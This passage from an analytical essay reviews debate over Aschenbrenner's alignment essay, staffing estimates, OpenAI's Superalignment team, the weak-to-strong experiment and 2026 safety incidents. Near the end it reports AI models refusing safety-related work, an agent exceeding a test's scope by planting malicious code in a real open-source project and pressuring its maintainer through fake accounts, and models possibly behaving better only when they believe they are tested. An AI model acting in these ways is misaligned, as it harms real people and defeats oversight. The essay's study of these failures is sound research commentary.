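Colbourn replied that the system might manipulate people into giving permission. Malde partly accepted this, and imagined an AI that has learned that people value their health and talks a smoker out of a cigarette against his wishes. He thought this might be acceptable if the AI had studied people for long enough, but he worried about what it would learn from irrational or bad people. Colbourn also objected, more fundamentally, that Russell's principles describe the objective a system should have, but training might produce a system that pursues something else. Malde had not come across this problem, and was quite uncertain after watching a video about it that Colbourn recommended. Aschenbrenner had made the same point against the paperclip story, and could have given it as his reason for leaving Russell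 out.

### Kulveit's dilemma

Kulveit's most serious objection was about how closely today's systems resemble the dangerous ones. He gave lying as an example. Current models sometimes state falsehoods that people can catch, while a superhuman model might lie in ways that no human could recognise. Researchers can study the second problem now if it is continuous with the first, but otherwise they will not learn much about it from experiments on current models. Kulveit thought that different parts of the essay implied different answers, and they do. Aschenbrenner predicted that existing methods would fail on superhuman systems, but also that researchers would find better methods by experimenting with existing systems.

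Kulveit wrote in a parenthesis that he thought the problem itself was somewhat continuous, but that many solutions with a human in the loop were not, and would just break down. Aschenbrenner could have accepted this. On that reading, a superhuman model's lies are much like any others, except that nobody can mark them wrong. Researchers can imitate that condition, as Burns and colleagues did by withholding the correct answers while they trained their probe. The imitation is imperfect, because a model that knows more than its examiners may have ways of misleading them that today's models lack. Aschenbrenner offered no test of how good an imitation has to be.

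A LessWrong reader cited the same difficulty to argue that the field needed more galaxy-brained proofs, but admitted there was a solid chance that this was rationalisation. Aschenbrenner expected alignment to advance as deep learning had, but the reader thought the two were fundamentally different. Researchers trying to improve a model's performance need to find only one thing that works, while those trying to align it have to find every way it might go wrong. Performance researchers also get quick feedback, can start again when something breaks, and count a better score as success. Alignment researchers in 2023 could not test whether a technique would work on models built on new principles, had no score known to guarantee that an AGI was aligned, and would be unable to start again after a failure once the models under test were dangerous enough.

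This is a better argument for theory than Hallgren's because it explains why a method that worked so well in capabilities research might fail here. But it does not show that proofs would succeed, because a proof about a future system rests on assumptions about that system, and the new principles that would invalidate an experiment could also invalidate those assumptions.

### Who counts, and would more of them help?

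Charlie Guthmann asked what separates a safety researcher from a capabilities researcher. A friend of his was doing a doctorate in machine learning, barely knew of effective altruism and would never have called himself a safety researcher. Yet most of the friend's work seemed to be about how systems behave in situations unlike their training data, which sounded to Guthmann a lot like safety. Another reader replied that this might be routine testing, which people often do to improve a model's performance. Lizka shared Guthmann's doubt about comparing the two groups, but added that not all capabilities work can be defended as relevant to safety.

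What counts as safety research greatly affects the ratio of 300 to one. If just 1 per cent of the 100,000 machine-learning researchers were doing work like that of Guthmann's friend, and it counted, there would be 1,300 safety researchers and the ratio would fall to about 75 to one. The definition matters less to Aschenbrenner's main complaint, that hardly anyone was working on how to supervise superhuman systems. Judging by Guthmann's description, the friend wasn't working on that either. Stephen McAleese, whose 2022 estimate was the source of the figure of 300, was most surprised by how small OpenAI's team was.

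One commenter found the ratio encouraging. In a message posted to both forums, this reader argued that humanity had not really tried to solve alignment yet, and urged people on the sidelines to publish their ideas and apply for funding: "There's no cavalry coming - we are the cavalry." The message included a striking concession, that the whole alignment field had plausibly done more harm than good so far. But with 100,000 people already advancing capabilities, one more who did so by accident would be a drop in the bucket. (Sanjay replied that the comment seemed designed to inspire, which was not what he read comments for.)

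Gaensbauer thought the danger was larger. He wrote that investing heavily in alignment through machine learning often means, in practice, helping to advance capabilities, especially inside companies, and that this was a major reason conscientious researchers had avoided it. The drop-in-the-bucket reply works for one recruit but not for the billion-dollar projects Aschenbrenner was asking for. Some of the results would also be hard to separate from capabilities work, since a technique that makes a model reveal what it knows also makes it more useful. Gaensbauer nonetheless called the experiments Aschenbrenner recommended as exciting as any new direction he had heard of in the past year, and told him to stop reviewing the field and write up his proposals.

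Some LessWrong readers doubted Aschenbrenner's view that the obstacle was a shortage of candidates. One had applied to DeepMind's scalable alignment team and found that it had a small, fixed number of places, which went to others. The same reader found it hard to become a better candidate, because working directly on the problem required access to nearly cutting-edge models, and outsiders had only toy models or theory to work with. Another had left a technology job a year and a half earlier and reported that funding was hard to get even with a good record. Two people's experiences prove little about the whole field, but they suggest that some of the talent Aschenbrenner wanted was already trying to enter it.

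### The missing action plan

The essay called for an effort on the scale of the moon landing, but Denise Melchin pointed out fifteen minutes after it went up that it contained no clear actions. Suppose, she wrote, that Aschenbrenner convinced her, most of the EA Forum and half the university-educated professionals in his city. "What, concretely, should we do now?"

Sanjay replied that alignment researchers did have a concrete step to take in doing more work like that of Burns and colleagues. He accepted that Aschenbrenner had been less precise about what everyone else could do, and suggested that people in finance, for example, could use their influence to encourage alignment work. Another commenter thought the essay was mainly motivational, and pointed Melchin to the career advice group 80,000 Hours for ideas. These replies leave most of her question unanswered. Somebody on LessWrong similarly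 asked for research ideas that people could pursue without access to big models.

The essay called for action without specifying any, so readers were left to choose their own. One LessWrong reader, whose company was offering research grants to draw social scientists into alignment, planned to write to every member of the Australian parliament that weekend and to every university in the country the next. Another reader advised against it, saying the campaign was not obviously good and might be quite bad.

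### Covid and China

Aschenbrenner's comparison with covid divided LessWrong more than the EA Forum. Several readers were not reassured by it, because governments had acted late, made large mistakes and then failed to prepare for the next pandemic. One pointed out that covid gave visible warning, whereas everything might look normal the day before an AI catastrophe. Another argued that covid and climate change were easy problems that had cost 10 to 100 times more than necessary. By that standard, if 1 per cent of the future's value would be lost even with the best possible response to AI, between 10 per cent and all of it might be lost with the actual response. A sceptic replied that nobody can measure what a perfect response to covid would have cost.

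Defenders said the critics had missed the point, since Aschenbrenner was predicting a moment of realisation and had not praised the measures that followed. That is a fair reading, and in his companion post he expected the response to AI to be clumsy. One defender added that society should get at least one such moment unless AI improves extremely fast and companies release few misaligned models beforehand. But such a moment is a reason for optimism only if people then do something useful, and on that point the critics had the stronger argument.

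The phrase that drew the sharpest reaction was about China. Aschenbrenner had worried that uncertainty about alignment might stop developers from deploying a system when they really should, "e.g. to beat China". Ward A, an EA Forum user in Norway, did not want to be included in Aschenbrenner's "we" and asked him to leave China out of it because "that's where my friends live". Another reader defended the sentiment, arguing that an AGI built in a free country would probably embody better values, but admitted that the American government also used AI in oppressive ways. This reader cited Karnofsky's distinction between a "competition" frame, which is about who builds AGI, and a "caution" frame, which is about whether they build it too hastily. Karnofsky had warned that most people drift towards the competition frame and neglect the caution frame.

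Ward A then explained that the objection was narrower than it had sounded. Ward A would much rather Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk had the main say over AGI than Xi Jinping, but argued that people who mean Xi or the Chinese government should say so, because talk of beating "China" encourages hostility towards everybody who lives there.

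## Evidence on the disputed points: staffing, large projects and experiments

By 2025 the technical field had about twice as many people as in the count Aschenbrenner used. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that 67 active organisations together had the equivalent of 604 full-time technical staff. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". He fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to the data, which would give about 730 people in 2026 if it held.

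The guess may well be low. McAleese estimated that 40 people worked on safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40, and another was surprised by the low figures for DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese replied that he had included only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and that he could be underestimating such fast-growing companies. A third reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, as if he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the true 2025 total would be 50 to 100 per cent higher. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to a simpler method, which gives every organisation its present headcount from the day it was founded. That explains why the older figures rose, but the newest one may still leave people out.

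Nobody can recompute the ratio of 300 to one precisely, because McAleese did not count capabilities researchers. If Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers still held, the ratio would have fallen to about 165 to one. But another of McAleese's readers estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. Two and a half years of that growth would raise the 100,000 to roughly 190,000 to 230,000, and the ratio to between 320 and 380 to one. If McAleese also missed half the safety researchers, the ratio would be between 160 and 190 to one. So alignment may have gained or lost ground, but capabilities researchers still greatly outnumber safety researchers.

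The 604 also include many people whose work Aschenbrenner would not have counted as tackling the core problem. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* he was very excited about evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, but he classed them as governance because they gain time without solving any technical problem. McAleese's table has 100 people at three organisations that specialise in evaluations. Another 122 work at organisations McAleese lists under interpretability, including everyone he counted at Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner doubted that interpretability would be ready in time. These two groups make up more than a third of the total.

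In the comments, one reader compared the field with other big technical projects, using figures from ChatGPT's web search. The Apollo programme had about 400,000 people, the Human Genome Project about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine about 2,000. The commenter concluded that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major problem. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. In 2025, alignment had less than a third as many researchers as the vaccine project, the smallest of the three.

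### The Superalignment team

OpenAI came closest to the large project Aschenbrenner wanted. On 5 July 2023, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced that they would lead a new team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over the same period.

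Much of the announcement resembles Aschenbrenner's essay, and it lists him as a contributor. Sutskever and Leike wrote that RLHF would fail once people could no longer supervise the models, called the problem "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and appealed to experts who had never worked on alignment. They added in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers, which is close to the clear demonstration Aschenbrenner had asked for in his companion post.

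The plan, however, was a version of what he had ranked as Plan B or Plan E. The team would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To align that first system, the team would use AI to help evaluate AI, and study how models generalise from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them. This last step partly substitutes for the clinical trials that tested Operation Warp Speed's vaccines, but it covers only the kinds of misalignment researchers know how to create.

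OpenAI apparently never gave the team the computing power it had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who all said that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. The team got a much smaller allocation in the ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for more. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the promised amount, so it could have meant 5 per cent a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

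Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. By August, Fortune (2024) had reported that Collin Burns and several other researchers had left too.

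Aschenbrenner had blamed the small size of OpenAI's alignment team on a shortage of good researchers, and believed the company would love to hire more. The team's history only partly supports this. OpenAI assembled more than three times the seven people he counted, though some came from its existing teams. The team was then short of computing power, which OpenAI had but chose to use for other things. This also counts against the prediction in his companion post that commercial self-interest would push companies towards alignment, although he was thinking of a later time, when the public would be more alarmed.

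Funding outside the companies has been much smaller. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced the first 60 projects funded by its Alignment Project, with total funding of £27 million, less than a twentieth of a billion dollars. The companies' own budgets are harder to estimate. If each of McAleese's 604 people cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, the whole field would have been spending about $600 million a year. At that rate it would spend Aschenbrenner's billion in less than two years, but the money would be spread across 67 organisations and dozens of different agendas, whereas he wanted a concerted effort.

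### GPT-2 supervises GPT-4

The Superalignment team carried out an experiment of the kind the essay recommended. Burns, Pavel Izmailov and ten colleagues, including Aschenbrenner, published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023. They had a small model supervise a large one as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model, since no superhuman model existed.

The researchers first trained a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, on the correct answers to a task. That model then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and they trained GPT-4 on those labels. They also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. GPT-4 would do no better than the weak model if it only learned to copy it, but if the labels were enough for GPT-4 to recognise the task, it might use its own knowledge and do much better.

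The team measured this with the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half of the 30-point gap, and one that scores 60 has recovered none of it.

The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between itself and its GPT-2-level supervisor. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its confident answers where they differed from the supervisor's. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap when the two models were closer in ability.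 The method did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task that RLHF depends on and where the method would have been most immediately useful. Students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap on this task, and hardly ever more than a fifth.

Kahn described the paper as "successfully getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one", which is too generous. The weak model supplied training labels, and the experiment didn't test whether it could control a strong model that was trying to get around it. Sutskever and Leike had already acknowledged this kind of gap in a footnote to the July announcement, warning that future models might be able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

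Burns and his co-authors also described two ways their set-up might be easier than the real problem. A future model will have been trained on a huge amount of human writing and will be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, so it may imitate its supervisors more easily than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do the tasks in the experiment. No such text exists for tasks beyond human ability, so a superhuman model's knowledge of them may be harder to bring out.

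The experiment is still a better answer to Kulveit's dilemma than anything in the essay. Kulveit had asked why experiments on today's models should tell us about superhuman ones, and this experiment imitated the future problem, with a measured result and a written account of its known flaws. It shows that a model can outperform a poor supervisor, but not how much of the gap a superhuman model would recover. Nobody could calculate that in the real case, because the formula requires a performance ceiling that can't be measured without correct answers. The 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues make this more worrying, because the methods that proved unreliable included easy-to-hard training, which is closely related to this approach.

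### Leaving alignment research to AI

In 2023, Aschenbrenner found it embarrassing that the companies' best plan was to use barely aligned AI systems for alignment research. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, he proposed much the same plan in the superalignment chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He no longer thought people could directly align vastly superhuman systems, because the gap in intelligence was too wide. They would have to "muddle through" with systems somewhat more capable than themselves, using scalable oversight, generalisation research like the weak-to-strong experiment, interpretability and adversarial testing. If that made those systems trustworthy enough, millions of copies could work on aligning their successors.

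Aschenbrenner still thought the problem was solvable and still worried about how little time there would be to solve it. He expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later, so the most important research would have to happen within months. Automated researchers would relieve the human bottleneck he had worried about in 2023 only if people could trust them without checking everything they did, which is the original difficulty with GPT-7.

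Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence might be only 5 or 15 years away, that it was an overwhelmingly important development, and that the companies building it were not serious about the main risks. But he thought technical alignment work was not going to succeed in the time available. He still wanted some people to continue it, since nobody could rule out a string of breakthroughs, and he favoured pursuing several options in parallel. He objected that Aschenbrenner's plan would improve humanity's prospects only if alignment could be solved in time, and that it included no alternative.

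That is a little harsh, since Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead partly so that it could slow down at the critical moment. But such a lead provides only months of extra time. That would help if alignment needed a bit more work but would be useless if it needed decades, and the two men disagreed mainly about which was more likely.

By 2026, AI systems were doing some of the work of supervising other AI systems. That summer, Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. As it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

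An earlier, smaller search, which Anthropic had also delegated to AI, missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four. Anthropic came across them while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. This is a modest version of what Aschenbrenner worried about. People can check any incident the reviewing model flags, but they cannot easily check the millions of transcripts it does not flag. Reading transcripts is also very different from inventing a new alignment method, which is what his 2024 plan most needs AI to do.

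A company that gives such work to a model also needs to know that the model will not sabotage it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do safety-related work. The person who asked for the work can see a refusal, but might not notice sabotage by a more capable model.

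### An attack on a real developer

Aschenbrenner thought RLHF worked well on the models of 2023. An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that he overrated current methods, or at least that they have not improved enough for the tasks companies now give models.

To test how good AI agents were at hacking, AISI had Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict Anthropic's models in this area were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Other models did so too, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted AISI's overall figure of 19 instances in 122 attempts across two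 challenges.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

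In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to test whether the model had thought it was all part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case.

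This differs from the failure Aschenbrenner predicted, because a rater wouldn't need superhuman abilities to see that deceiving a stranger into accepting malicious code is wrong. The model itself could give the right answer when asked. Its training had apparently taught it to recognise harmful conduct without reliably preventing that conduct during a long task. The absence of safeguards only partly excuses the result, because safeguards limit what a model can do with its hacking skills, whereas alignment is supposed to affect what it tries to do. Still, the tests were deliberately permissive, so the 9 runs in 43 are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

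Aschenbrenner was nearly right on another point. He had imagined a company that fixes every failure it finds and still cannot tell whether the next model is safe. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from this awareness. If it came from awareness, the newer models might behave worse when they believe nobody is testing them. In September 2026, by contrast, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.
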